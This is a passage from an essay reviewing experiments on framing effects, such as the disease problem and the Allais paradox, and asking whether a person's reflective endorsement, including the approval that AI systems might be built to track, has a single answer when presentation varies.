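# Framing-Dependent Preferences and Whether Arguments Can Be Presented Neutrally

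## What does it mean for a preference to depend on framing, and why does it matter for endorsement?

People often answer the same question differently when its wording, order or emphasis changes. Psychologists call this a framing effect. Most writers now use "frame" to mean a feature of how a choice is presented, such as the wording, the order of the options or the default, that can change a person's verdict but supposedly has no bearing on which option is better. Psychologists established the effect in experiments on decision-making, and economists and philosophers took it up because many of their theories treat what a person prefers, or would prefer after some thought, as authoritative.

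*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) separates three meanings of "preference": a disposition to choose one option over another, a liking for it, and a judgment that it is better all things considered. These can differ, as when someone likes cake more than fruit, judges that fruit would be better, and eats whichever is nearer. Economists have usually inferred preferences from choices. If a person takes x when y was also available, they say the person has a revealed preference for x. This inference works only if the choice depends on x and y themselves. If the person takes x under one description of the pair and y under another, the same method yields two contradictory preferences.

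Theories of rational choice rule this out by a requirement called description invariance, or just invariance. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, state it as the demand that a person's ranking of options should not depend on how anyone describes them. They add a practical test. If people recognise two versions of a problem as equivalent when they see them side by side, then the two versions should draw the same choice when people see them separately. Other axioms of decision theory have had serious critics for decades, but Kahneman and Tversky count invariance among the two principles that every analysis of rational choice contains. (The other is dominance: an option that is at least as good in every respect, and better in one, should win.)

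### The disease problem

The best-known violation comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, who gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. The questionnaires asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. Two programmes were available, with exact scientific estimates of their consequences. One group of students read about the programmes in terms of lives saved, and another read the same cover story with the programmes described in terms of deaths.

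| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | A: 200 people will be saved. 72% chose it. | B: 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 that no one will. 28% chose it. |
| Lives lost (155 students) | C: 400 people will die. 22% chose it. | D: 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that 600 will. 78% chose it. |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so A and C seem to be the same programme described differently, as do B and D. The gamble saves 200 people on average, as many as the certain programme. Yet 72 percent of the students chose the certain programme under the first wording, and only 22 percent did under the second. No student saw both versions, so the figures do not show any one person's choice changing. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students (72 minus 22 percent) would have chosen the certain programme under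 the first wording and the gamble under the second. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Their explanation is prospect theory, a model of choice in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point. Write v for the value a person attaches to a gain or loss, with v(0) = 0. Each further life saved adds a little less value than the one before, so saving 200 people for certain is worth more than a third of the value of saving 600:

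v(200) > 1/3 · v(600)

The "saved" wording puts the reference point at 600 dead, and from there the certain programme looks better. The "die" wording puts the reference point at nobody dead. Each further death now adds a little less badness, so 400 certain deaths are worse than two-thirds of the badness of 600:

v(−400) < 2/3 · v(−600)

From there the gamble looks better. People also give moderate and high probabilities less than their full weight, which reinforces both choices. Each choice follows from a common attitude that seems reasonable enough on its own, rather than from an arithmetic mistake, and the wording determines which attitude people act on.

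### Four ways a presentation can vary

A presentation is the combination of wording, order, emphasis and medium used to put the considerations to someone. The disease problem changes only the wording. Changing the order, emphasis or medium raises different problems, and it helps to treat the problems separately.

In equivalent rewording, two descriptions carry the same information, or appear to. Tversky and Kahneman give an example from the economist Richard Thaler. When shops wanted to charge more for card purchases than for cash, card industry representatives asked them to call the difference a cash discount rather than a card surcharge. The customer faces the same two prices either way, but a surcharge feels like a loss and a missed discount feels like a forgone gain, which people accept more readily. Effects of this sort are the easiest to call mistakes, because nothing changed that could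 give the customer a reason to choose differently.

Emphasis is a harder case because a speaker can choose among considerations that are all true but are not restatements of one another. Kahneman and Tversky ask whether people should judge a public health policy by its effect on overall mortality, on mortality from disease, or on deaths from the one disease in question. Preventing 200 deaths looks like a large effect compared with 600 deaths from that disease, but a tiny one compared with all the deaths in a country in a year. Someone who changes their mind on seeing the second comparison may have learned something, so the change does not violate invariance. Still, nobody can give every true comparison equal prominence, so whoever writes a briefing has to choose what to put first.

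A verdict is path-dependent if it changes when the same considerations are presented in a different order. Two commenters on *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post about inferring a person's values from behaviour so that an AI could pursue them, offered guesses about this, without data. One thought it trivially true that a person's values could depend on which of two moral writers they read first. The other suspected that even someone's considered life goals would differ if they heard convincing argument A and never heard B, or the reverse. That is strictly a difference in which arguments the person hears, but order has the same effect when they make up their mind before hearing the second argument. The first commenter hoped that such flips would be rare for the things one cares about most, at least without pressure from someone who did not mean to help.

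Preferences can also depend on how people are asked to respond, even when the options and their description stay fixed. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1971 finding by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic that people who put a cash price on each of several gambles rank them systematically differently from people who compare the gambles directly. Anyone who wants to know which gamble a person favours must therefore decide whether to ask for a price or a choice. Similarly, someone seeking approval must decide whether to ask for a score, a ranking or a yes.

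### Who relies on reflective endorsement

Arguably, what counts is not a person's first reaction but their reflective endorsement, the verdict they would reach after considering the relevant facts and arguments. A patient who wants a drug, but stops wanting it on learning what it does to the liver, does not endorse the first wish on reflection. Tversky and Kahneman noticed that rational choice theory tacitly relies on this idea. The theory tells people to make their preferences consistent without advising them how. It assumes that someone who carefully answers the question "What do I really want?" will end up with a coherent set, an assumption that Tversky and Kahneman's results led them to doubt.

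Several fields depend on something like that answer. Some philosophers define a person's good by informed desire, meaning what the person would want if they knew enough. Economists who judge policies by their effect on welfare usually treat people's choices as the best evidence of what is good for them, so choices that conflict provide conflicting evidence.

The idea also appears in AI research. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay Paul Christiano first posted in December 2014, proposes an alternative to machines that pursue goals of their own. In the essay, an AI system called Arthur is meant to track the approval of a human overseer called Hugh. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Arthur predicts the ratings, Hugh need not actually give any, and a predicted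 rating can reflect more thought than he would have time for in practice.

For a system that can answer questions in ordinary language, Christiano defines Hugh's approval of an action as the rating Hugh would give if he understood the situation, were asked how good the action is on a scale from 0 to 1, and had a few hours to answer. Christiano chose a few hours because he worried that a very long period of thought might change Hugh's priorities in strange ways, and he expected that an afternoon at a desk under normal conditions would not. The definition fixes much of the presentation, including the wording of the question, the form of the answer and the time allowed, but it leaves open how Hugh comes to understand the situation. If Arthur were choosing between the two disease programmes, Hugh would count as understanding the situation whether he had learned of the certain programme as 200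 survivors or as 400 deaths, but if he reacted as most of the students did, his rating would depend on which description he had heard.

The essay is now twelve years old, and developers today train language models mostly to predict human-written text, using people's ratings only at a later stage, alongside feedback from AI systems. The appeal to reflection has still lasted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe proposals for AI systems to serve the preferences a person would have if they were better informed or had thought harder about what they value. They regard this as a partial solution at best and would rather align a system with the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, uses reflection as a test in one place, where it says a user's reliance on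 the model is acceptable if it is of a kind the person "would endorse on reflection". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, has no explicit test of this kind, but in it OpenAI too asks models to understand people's intentions and values when their instructions don't cover a situation.

### The argument that endorsement may be undefined

Together, the experiments and the appeal to reflection raise a worry that goes beyond biased questionnaires and can be set out in steps.

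1. What a person endorses on reflection is the verdict they would reach after considering the relevant facts and arguments.
2. A person can consider facts and arguments only if they come in some wording, some order and with some emphasis.
3. For some questions, different presentations, each of them acceptable, would lead the same person to different verdicts.
4. For those questions, none of the acceptable presentations has more authority than the others.
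5. So for those questions there is no single fact about what the person would endorse on reflection.

This conclusion applies only to questions on which acceptable presentations lead to different verdicts, and most questions may not be like that. Even in these cases, it can be true that Hugh would approve of the programme with the certain outcome after hearing about survivors and reject it after hearing about deaths. But there is no fact about what he would approve of regardless of the presentation, which is what a theory of his good, or a machine built to track his approval, was going to use.

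Each step has its critics. One objection is that a verdict counts as endorsement only if the person reached it for good reasons. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that "What will I feel then?" is sometimes a more useful question than what one wants now, which would let people choose between frames by the quality of the later experience. But they also note that the frame can change the experience, since a loss may hurt less when a person thinks of it as the cost of some benefit. The claim that considerations must come in some form is hard to dispute for actual human beings. But some informed-desire theories appeal to a person who has all the facts vividly in mind at once, and for such a person order and emphasis might make no difference.

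Whether acceptable presentations lead to different verdicts is largely an empirical question. The two disease wordings may differ in meaning, or the effect may fade once people think carefully. Kahneman and Tversky report that the effect persists when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. When shown the conflict, these people were puzzled, and after rereading they still wanted the certain programme in one version, the gamble in the other, and consistency as well. This suggests that the effect may survive reflection, but philosophers have in mind much more reflection than a few minutes of puzzlement.

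For at least some framing effects, one presentation has more authority than another. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two decisions to make together. In one, 84 percent took a sure gain of $240 over a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000. In the other, 87 percent took a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Seventy-three percent of the students chose both popular options, which together amount to a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The two unpopular options together amount to a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the combined bets to another 86 students, all of them took the better one. The combined presentation deserves more trust because it reveals an advantage that everyone accepts as decisive. In the disease problem,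 neither wording reveals an advantage that the other hides, and Tversky and Kahneman concede that it is not obvious which of the two preferences a person should give up.

Someone who grants all four premises can still resist the last step, which assumes that a single fact about endorsement could come only from a privileged presentation. It might instead come from some combination of the verdicts under all the presentations, or from a stable preference that underlies the verdicts and that each frame distorts. Tversky and Kahneman compare frames to viewpoints in a mountain range. A traveller who sees first one peak and then the other as taller concludes that one of the impressions is wrong, not that the peaks have no height. The comparison supports this objection only if preferences have something that corresponds to a mountain's height, and Tversky and Kahneman introduced it partly to point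 out that decision-making has no such objective standard.

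## Do framing effects disappear when people reflect?

If framing effects are slips of attention, they should fade when people think harder, and they would then tell us little about what people endorse on reflection. Psychologists and economists have tested this using different kinds of reflection. Some asked people to think harder about one version of a problem. Others showed each person both versions, gave them written arguments, or pointed out that two of their own answers conflicted. Extra thought about a single version barely reduces the effect, whereas people who see that their own answers conflict make them consistent about half the time.

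### Thinking harder about a single version

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave 365 Princeton undergraduates up to seven framing problems. Each student saw only one version of a problem. All students completed the Need for Cognition scale, which uses 18 statements to measure how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. Half had to write a short rationale for each choice. All seven problems produced framing effects. In the disease problem, 28 percent chose the gamble under the "saved" wording and 68 percent under the "die" wording. In a choice between surgery and radiation for cancer, 27 percent preferred radiation after reading survival rates and 51 percent after reading mortality rates.

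Thoughtful students were just as susceptible to framing as other students. LeBoeuf and Shafir scored each student from 0 to 1 by how often their answers followed the frame, so students who ignored frames would average 0.5. The actual average was 0.63, and the scores had a correlation of 0.02 with Need for Cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking. Writing a rationale did not reduce framing effects either. Of 28 statistical tests that could have linked extra thought to smaller effects, only one was significant, and it linked extra thought to a larger effect. In the cancer problem, the frame affected only the students who had to give reasons.

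Some earlier results had suggested that reflection does reduce framing effects. Miller and Fagley found in 1991 that the difference between "lives saved" and "lives lost" disappeared when people wrote down their reasons, and Sieck and Yates found in 1997 that it shrank. But LeBoeuf and Shafir note that Miller and Fagley failed to reproduce several standard framing effects even among people who gave no reasons. Sieck and Yates had people contemplate the problem for 50 minutes before choosing, and a gap of 18 percentage points between the wordings remained. This is much closer to what philosophers mean by reflection than writing a one-line rationale, so the result is some evidence that long thought weakens the effect. However, LeBoeuf and Shafir suggest that people may have forgotten the original wording during the wait.

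Philosophers should be good at resisting framing effects, since they spend their careers testing judgments against redescribed cases. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Participants answered a version of the disease problem and a similar problem about a nuclear meltdown, one in the "saved" wording and the other in the "die" wording. A randomly chosen half were asked to reflect, considering arguments against their first inclination and other ways of describing the case. They also had to wait 15 seconds before the questionnaire would accept an answer. With these instructions, the median time spent on the first of these problems rose from 45 to 77 seconds.

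On that first problem, 79 percent of the philosophers chose the gamble under the "die" wording and 32 percent under the "saved" wording. Among the other academics, 83 and 43 percent did. The instructions to reflect did not shrink the gap in either group. Sixty-two percent of the philosophers said they already knew about framing effects, and 13 percent claimed expertise on them, but neither of these subgroups was less susceptible.

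The same participants judged trolley problems, in which someone can save five people from a runaway boxcar by causing one death. In one case the person flips a switch to divert the boxcar onto a sidetrack, and in another they push a hiker into its path. When the switch case came first, 24 percent gave the two actions the same moral rating, compared with 45 percent when the pushing case came first. Philosophy professors who specialised in ethics shifted at least as much as other philosophers. Instructions to reflect did change verdicts here, as participants who received them gave the two actions the same rating less often (39 percent against 54). But the order of the cases affected them as much as everyone else. According to a guest post on Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed these findings about philosophers.

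A minute or so at a keyboard is still not much time to reflect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman have found no evidence of a level of expertise that protects people from these effects, but they are still inclined to think one exists. They doubt, for example, that a philosopher who had written a classic paper on trolley problems would change position with the order of the cases.

### Seeing both versions

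Someone who sees only one wording has no conflict to notice, however hard they think. The readers Kahneman and Tversky described in 1984 had seen both versions of the disease problem and wanted to keep both answers while also being consistent, but the paper did not report how many such readers there were. In a second experiment, LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 292 Princeton undergraduates both versions about 50 minutes apart in a long questionnaire, with different names for the programmes so that students would not recognise the problem at once. Seventy-two percent gave the same answer both times. Of the 28 percent who switched, three quarters did so in the direction expected from the wording. The psychologist Deborah Frisch had found similar proportions in 1993.

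This time thoughtfulness did matter. Among students with high Need for Cognition scores, 79 percent chose the same option in both versions, against 65 percent of those with low scores. The thoughtful students were better at repeating their first answer, but that first answer followed the wording as closely as everyone else's did. Across the whole sample, 25 percent of students chose the gamble when they saw the "saved" version first, against 57 percent when they saw the "die" version first.

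If the two groups were alike, the gap of 32 points means that at least 32 in every 100 students would have given a different first answer had they seen the other wording first. Yet only about 21 in 100 (three quarters of 28) changed their answer with the wording when they saw both. By this rough calculation, at least 11 in 100 took their answer from the first wording and kept it under the second. These students count as consistent, but they would have chosen the other programme both times if the questionnaire had come in the other order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that, under both wordings, participants' second answers were closer to an even split than their first answers, as one would expect if some people carried a first answer over.

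Even this kind of consistency requires people to notice that the two problems match. LeBoeuf and Shafir cite a 2002 experiment by Levin and colleagues in which people saw the two versions a week apart. In that experiment, people who scored high on Need for Cognition were no more consistent than anyone else.

Frisch (1989), in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, observed that researchers who use the term "framing effect" assume that people would agree that the two versions are equivalent, and that nobody had tested this assumption. A person who answers two versions differently, compares them, and still thinks they pose different questions sees no inconsistency to resolve. Experimenters therefore have to ask people whether they see one.

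### Arguments for and against an axiom

In most accounts of reflective endorsement, a person weighs arguments, but none of these experiments supplied any. Most of the experiments that did supply arguments concern a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. The statistician Leonard Savage discussed a version with the following two choices.

- $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing.
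- An 11 percent chance of $500,000, or a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million.

Many people take the certain sum in the first pair and the larger prize in the second. This breaks the independence axiom, one of the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Write p ≻ q for "p is preferred to q". The axiom holds that mixing both options with the same third option r, in the same proportion, should not change the preference:

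if p ≻ q, then λp + (1 − λ)r ≻ λq + (1 − λ)r, for any λ above 0 and up to 1

Let p be $500,000 for certain and q a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. In each of Allais's two choices, one option gives p with probability λ = 0.11 and the other gives q with the same probability. The remaining 89% is identical for both options, $500,000 in the first choice and nothing in the second.

Savage, whose own theory includes a form of this axiom, at first made the popular choices. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, by Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, recounts how he then imagined a lottery with 100 numbered tickets and convinced himself that he had made an error. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option one takes, so only tickets 1 to 11 matter, and for those tickets the two pairs offer the same choice. Savage decided that he preferred the $500,000 option in both.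 His argument is good, but it also presents the problem in a new way. The table of tickets draws attention to where the options differ and away from the certainty that had made one of them attractive.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested in 1974 whether other people would follow Savage. Their subjects answered Allais's problem, read an argument for the pattern of choices they had not made, and then chose again. Few changed their answers. In a second experiment, subjects read arguments for both sides before choosing, both in Allais's problem and in Daniel Ellsberg's related problem about bets with unknown probabilities. They rated the argument against the axiom as more compelling in both problems, yet in Allais's problem most of them then chose as the axiom requires.

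The 1974 study used a small sample and imaginary money. Almost half a century later, *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* repeated the test with 147 subjects and real payments. It gave each subject arguments for the opposite behaviour to their own, and again people who had violated the axiom tended to keep violating it.

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reviews several other attempts at persuasion that had more success. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives written arguments for and against several axioms, then discussed the axioms with them for about half an hour. Most of their choices fitted the axioms either from the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that MacCrimmon had inadvertently pushed the executives towards his own view, so they left the discussion out. When Herbert Moskowitz gave people one written argument on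 each side in 1974, their choices moved only slightly towards the axiom. The discussion may have worked because it cleared up misunderstandings that written arguments would leave in place, or because the executives were swayed by an expert's presence, and these experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Confronting people with their own conflicts

A different approach is to find out which principles people already accept and then show them where they have broken one. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They presented six axioms as rules that a computer could apply on the subject's behalf. Under transitivity, for example, if the subject chose A over B and B over C, the computer would choose A over C. Subjects decided, with real money at stake, whether to let each rule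 choose for them or to make the choice themselves. To check that subjects were not simply accepting any rule they were offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one that would choose C over A. Subjects accepted the real axioms about 85 percent of the time and the opposites about 10 percent of the time.

Accepting an axiom did not make people better at following it. In lottery choices that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to provoke violations, subjects who had accepted an axiom broke it 30 percent of the time, and those who had declined it broke it 24 percent of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. The computer then showed subjects each violation beside the axiom it broke. They could change their choices, drop the axiom, do both, or leave everything as it was. In 468 such conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the axiom 47 percent of the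 time, dropped the axiom 13 percent of the time, and left the conflict in place 37 percent of the time.

The rates behind these averages differed widely between axioms. When subjects had chosen differently on two occasions from the same pair of lotteries, they made their choices consistent 79 percent of the time. For the independence axiom the figure was 34 percent. It was lowest, at 29 percent, for dominance, the rule that one should take a lottery that gives better chances at every level of prize. Yet 90 percent of subjects had accepted dominance, more than any other rule. When Tversky and Kahneman combined two bets so that one option was plainly better, all their students chose it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects received an explanation of how the rule applied to their choices, but some may not have understood it. Varaine has since reproduced and replicated the study, focusing on these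 differences between axioms.

Benjamin and colleagues tested something closer to framing in the ordinary sense. They asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary retirement investments and presented the same choice, by the axioms of expected utility theory, in several formats. One screen might show an investment as a tree with two chance events in a row, and another might show only the overall probability of each final income. Students chose differently between these two formats about a quarter of the time. Later in the session, the researchers showed students their conflicting answers on one screen and asked whether it made sense to make the same choice in both situations or different ones. As a placebo, they also did this for some pairs of answers that already agreed. The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later repeated the whole procedure.

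When these returning students had given conflicting answers, they revised them to agree 46.0 percent of the time. When their answers already agreed, they changed them only 1.9 percent of the time, so being asked to reconsider was not enough to make them change. Over several chances to revise, their inconsistency fell from 22.4 percent of possible cases at the start to 8.4 percent by the end of the second session. One kind of conflict did not decline. Some students chose differently at a later stage of an investment depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe option, and they did so about as often after all the reconsidering as before (13.9 and 14.2 percent).

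### How often people settle on one answer

After noticing a conflict, a person might settle on a single stable answer, resolve the conflict in whichever direction the presentation suggests, or keep both answers. The table shows how often people ended up consistent, but it doesn't separate the first two outcomes. In the Nielsen and Rehbeck rows, a few percent of cases ended in some other way.

| Experiment | What people saw | Ended consistent | Kept the conflict |
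|---|---|---|---|
| LeBoeuf and Shafir, disease problem | Both wordings, about 50 minutes apart | 72% of students | 28% of students |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, laboratory, six axioms | Their choices beside a rule they had accepted | 60% of conflicts | 37% of conflicts |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, online, independence | Same | 55% of conflicts | 40% of conflicts |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, online, opposite of independence | Same | 53% of conflicts | 41% of conflicts |
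| Benjamin and colleagues | Two of their own choices side by side | 46% of conflicts | Up to 54% of conflicts |

The two online rows come from a follow-up in which Nielsen and Rehbeck tested only the independence axiom and its opposite on 500 people. The opposite rule is absurd, since it would have someone who prefers p to q prefer the mixture containing q to the one containing p. A quarter of participants accepted it anyway. When it conflicted with their lottery choices, they changed those choices to fit it 31 percent of the time, the same rate as for people who had accepted the real axiom.

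The laboratory results are more encouraging. Subjects who had accepted both an axiom and its opposite changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 40 percent of conflicts and to fit the opposite in 19 percent. The comparison is fair because the same people faced both. If 19 percent is roughly how often people defer to any rule they have accepted, then about half of the revisions in favour of the axioms are due at least partly to the axioms themselves. This estimate is crude, and it would be lower for the online participants, who were probably less attentive. Together with the 11 or more in 100 Princeton students whose final choices followed whichever wording they saw first, these results suggest that a good part of people's consistency depends on how the conflict came to their attention.

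More reflective people were no more likely to side with the axiom, either. In the online study, participants with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers, changed their lottery choices in 36 percent of conflicts over independence and dropped the axiom in 17 percent. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27 percent and dropped the axiom in 30 percent.

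Showing that an answer is stable requires asking again later, and among these studies only Benjamin and colleagues did so. They compared each returning student's choices in the two sessions. Before any reconsidering, 68.1 percent of choices matched across sessions, and afterward 72.2 percent did. Most students faced different sums of money the second time, which could be a good reason to choose differently. But even among those who faced the same sums, the match rose only from 72.5 to 77.7 percent, so more than one choice in five still differed between sessions after two full rounds of reconsidering. Reconsidering removed most of the inconsistencies within a session but raised agreement between sessions by only about five points.

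Benjamin and colleagues take this gain as evidence that people were moving towards the same preferences in both sessions. The gain is statistically solid and would be hard to explain if reconsidered answers were arbitrary, but it is much smaller than the gain in consistency.

### Whether reflection finds a preference or makes one

Suppose a student revises two conflicting answers so that they agree. She may have preferred the safer investment all along and misread one of the screens, or she may have had no settled preference and formed one because someone asked her to choose. The difference matters for theories that treat her answer after reflection as evidence of what she already wanted.

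Benjamin and colleagues asked people why they had revised their choices. In 45.7 percent of cases, people said they had made a mistake when they first chose. In another 38.4 percent, they said that all the questions had changed what they wanted, and in 9.4 percent, that some of the options were equally good to them. Benjamin and colleagues count the 38.4 percent as endorsements of the axioms because they think deliberation helped these people understand their own preferences. That may be right, but at face value the answer describes a new preference, not the discovery of an old one. People are also not always good judges of why they revised a choice. Someone who has just changed their mind might well call the earlier choice a mistake because that sounds better.

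If people already have a preference, they should give the same answer whichever version they see first and whenever they are asked. By that test, reflection most clearly seems to reveal an existing preference when a person chose differently from the same pair of lotteries or lost track of the probabilities. People readily fix these inconsistencies, and hardly anyone defends them afterwards. The evidence is weaker for the disease problem, where the people who think hardest are the most consistent, but their answer still depends on which wording they saw first. The retest of the Cornell students falls somewhere in between. They had fewer inconsistencies at the start of the second session than at the start of the first, even when the sums of money were new. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that the students had learned to try harder to be consistent, which is different from remembering what they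 preferred.

A preference that someone forms during reflection might still deserve authority. Few people have a ready-made view about retirement portfolios, and one they reach carefully is surely better than a guess. But if reflection forms the preference, the conditions of reflection help determine which preference it will be. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes two ways experimenters have set up those conditions. Some, like Nielsen and Rehbeck, explain an axiom in the abstract, ask whether people accept it and then show them their violations. Others confront people directly with their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects changed their choices to fit the axiom in nearly half of their conflicts, whereas in experiments in the tradition of Slovic and Tversky, most violators kept their choices after reading an argument against them. The experiments used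 different lotteries and covered different axioms, so the method cannot explain the whole difference. The results are closer for the independence axiom, where even Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory subjects changed their choices in only a third of conflicts.

*The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* uses Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure to test whether people become more or less willing to call their own choices mistakes when the display makes it easy to see how the payoffs of two lotteries line up, much as Savage's tickets did. If they do, even people's judgments about which of their choices were mistakes depend on framing.

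Some of the people who looked at both of their answers and kept them were only tired. In a version of the experiment where choosing for oneself cost a dollar, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people left 33 percent of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 65 percent at their last. But the Cornell students usually gave other reasons for declining to revise. In a quarter of cases they said that some of the options were equally good to them, and in 57 percent that the two situations were different enough for them to want different choices. If they were right, they had not made a mistake, and further reflection would give them no reason to change.

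## When do two descriptions really present the same choice?

Many of the Cornell students who kept two conflicting answers said the two situations differed enough to justify different choices. Anyone who answers the two versions of the disease problem differently could say the same. To show that these people made an error, one must first show that they faced the same choice twice.

Kahneman and Tversky eventually left it to the people making the choice to decide whether two descriptions present the same one. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) quotes a preface in which Kahneman wrote that decision makers should consider both problems and determine for themselves whether the differences justify different choices. Kahneman expected people who show framing effects to wish that they didn't. Frisch pointed out in 1989 that nobody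 had checked, and in 1993 asked people who had shown framing effects whether the two versions of a problem should be treated the same. Of those who had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently, 69 percent in one experiment and 47 percent in another thought that both called for the same answer.

McKenzie and colleagues describe a newer experiment in which participants answered both versions of a slightly altered disease problem and then saw them side by side. Participants rated how reasonable it would be to answer the two differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.4, and it was 1.3 among those who had answered differently. Reading one argument for treating the versions alike and one against hardly changed the ratings. The figures exclude nearly half of the participants, who failed a question about the arguments, so inattention is unlikely to explain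 the ratings. Those who thought it reasonable to answer differently could still be wrong, but there are reasons to think that many of them are not.

### What a speaker's choice of words conveys

"Half-full" and "half-empty" are logically equivalent, since a glass that fits one description must fit the other. But people more often call a glass half-empty if it used to be full, so hearing "half-empty" gives a listener some evidence that someone has been drinking from it. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two descriptions information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used. On their view, logical equivalence alone doesn't oblige anyone to respond to two descriptions in the same way.

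The reasoning is a simple application of Bayes' theorem, which Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, set out as follows. Let "A" and "B" be the two descriptions and C some background fact that matters to the choice. Suppose speakers are more likely to use "A" when C is true than when it is false:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

Then a listener should think C more probable on hearing "A" than on hearing "B":

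P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

Two descriptions, A and B, can support different conclusions even if anybody who knows A can deduce B. A listener who hears "A" also learns that the speaker said "A", and can't deduce from this that the speaker said "B".

Sher and McKenzie had participants roll a six-sided die six times and describe the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white sides, and others had the reverse. When the die came up black three times and white three times, 83 percent of those with one black side described the result by the number of black rolls, against 36 percent of those with five black sides. Most participants mentioned the colour that had come up more often than they expected. For a listener who thinks the two dice equally likely and hears "black three times out of six", the probability that the die has one black side is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70 percent.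 If the speaker had counted white rolls instead, it would be about 21 percent.

Listeners pick up on this without being told to. In another experiment, participants had one full cup of water and one empty cup. The experimenter asked them to pour half the water into the empty cup and then place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on the table. Both cups now held the same amount, but participants asked to place a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full. Questionnaires showed that participants did not know what the experiment was about.

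The same logic applies when a doctor describes a treatment by its survival rate. Speakers tend to mention whatever is more common than usual, so "85 percent survive" suggests that the treatment does better than the alternatives, and "15 percent die" suggests that it does worse. The choice of wording can also reveal the speaker's opinion. When Sher and McKenzie had people describe a research team to a manager, those who had read that the team was brilliant were much more likely to report its rate of successful projects than those who had read that it was hopeless, although the rate was the same.

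None of this proves that such inferences cause framing effects. The best evidence that they do comes from a 2017 study by Leong and colleagues, which McKenzie and colleagues summarise. People in one group rated a basketball player more highly if they read that he "made 40% of shots" than if they read that he "missed 60%". A second group read one of these descriptions and estimated how a typical player performs, and those who read "made" gave lower estimates. A third group rated the player after reading both figures, so that neither wording had an advantage, along with an estimate from someone in the second group. They still rated him more highly when the estimate came from someone who had read "made". The effect was much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess what was typical. It was not smaller among them when the question was about a medical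 treatment.

Later tests give the theory only partial support. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,211 participants. Framing effects consistently shrank when the speaker and listener were competitors, as they should if people treat a choice of words as advice. The effects should also shrink when the speaker has little freedom to choose the words, because the wording then reveals little about what the speaker thinks, but this happened only occasionally. Perhaps people don't think about how free a speaker was unless they have some reason for suspicion. Or perhaps part of the effect doesn't come from inference, and positive words simply bring good things to mind.

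Even a competent inference can lead to a false belief. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave American adults a report that girls and boys perform equally well in maths. Some read that girls do as well as boys, which makes boys the standard of comparison, and others read that boys do as well as girls. Participants who were better at working out what such sentences imply, as measured in a separate test about fictional peoples, were more likely to think the group used as the standard had more natural skill. Their scores for enjoying effortful thought made no difference, and such scores had not protected the Princeton students either. These participants understood how people talk, but the experimenters had assigned the wording at random, so it was not evidence about maths ability.

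Information leakage is a comparatively mild problem for reflective endorsement. If a patient favors a treatment because "85 percent survive" sounds better than usual, a doctor can tell them the usual survival rate. If the wording then matters less, as the basketball results suggest it should, the patient's judgments under the two wordings came from different beliefs and don't conflict. Doctors still can't avoid giving signals altogether. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) regard framing as an unavoidable feature of communication, and even a doctor who gives both the survival and death rates has to put one first.

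### Whether "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200

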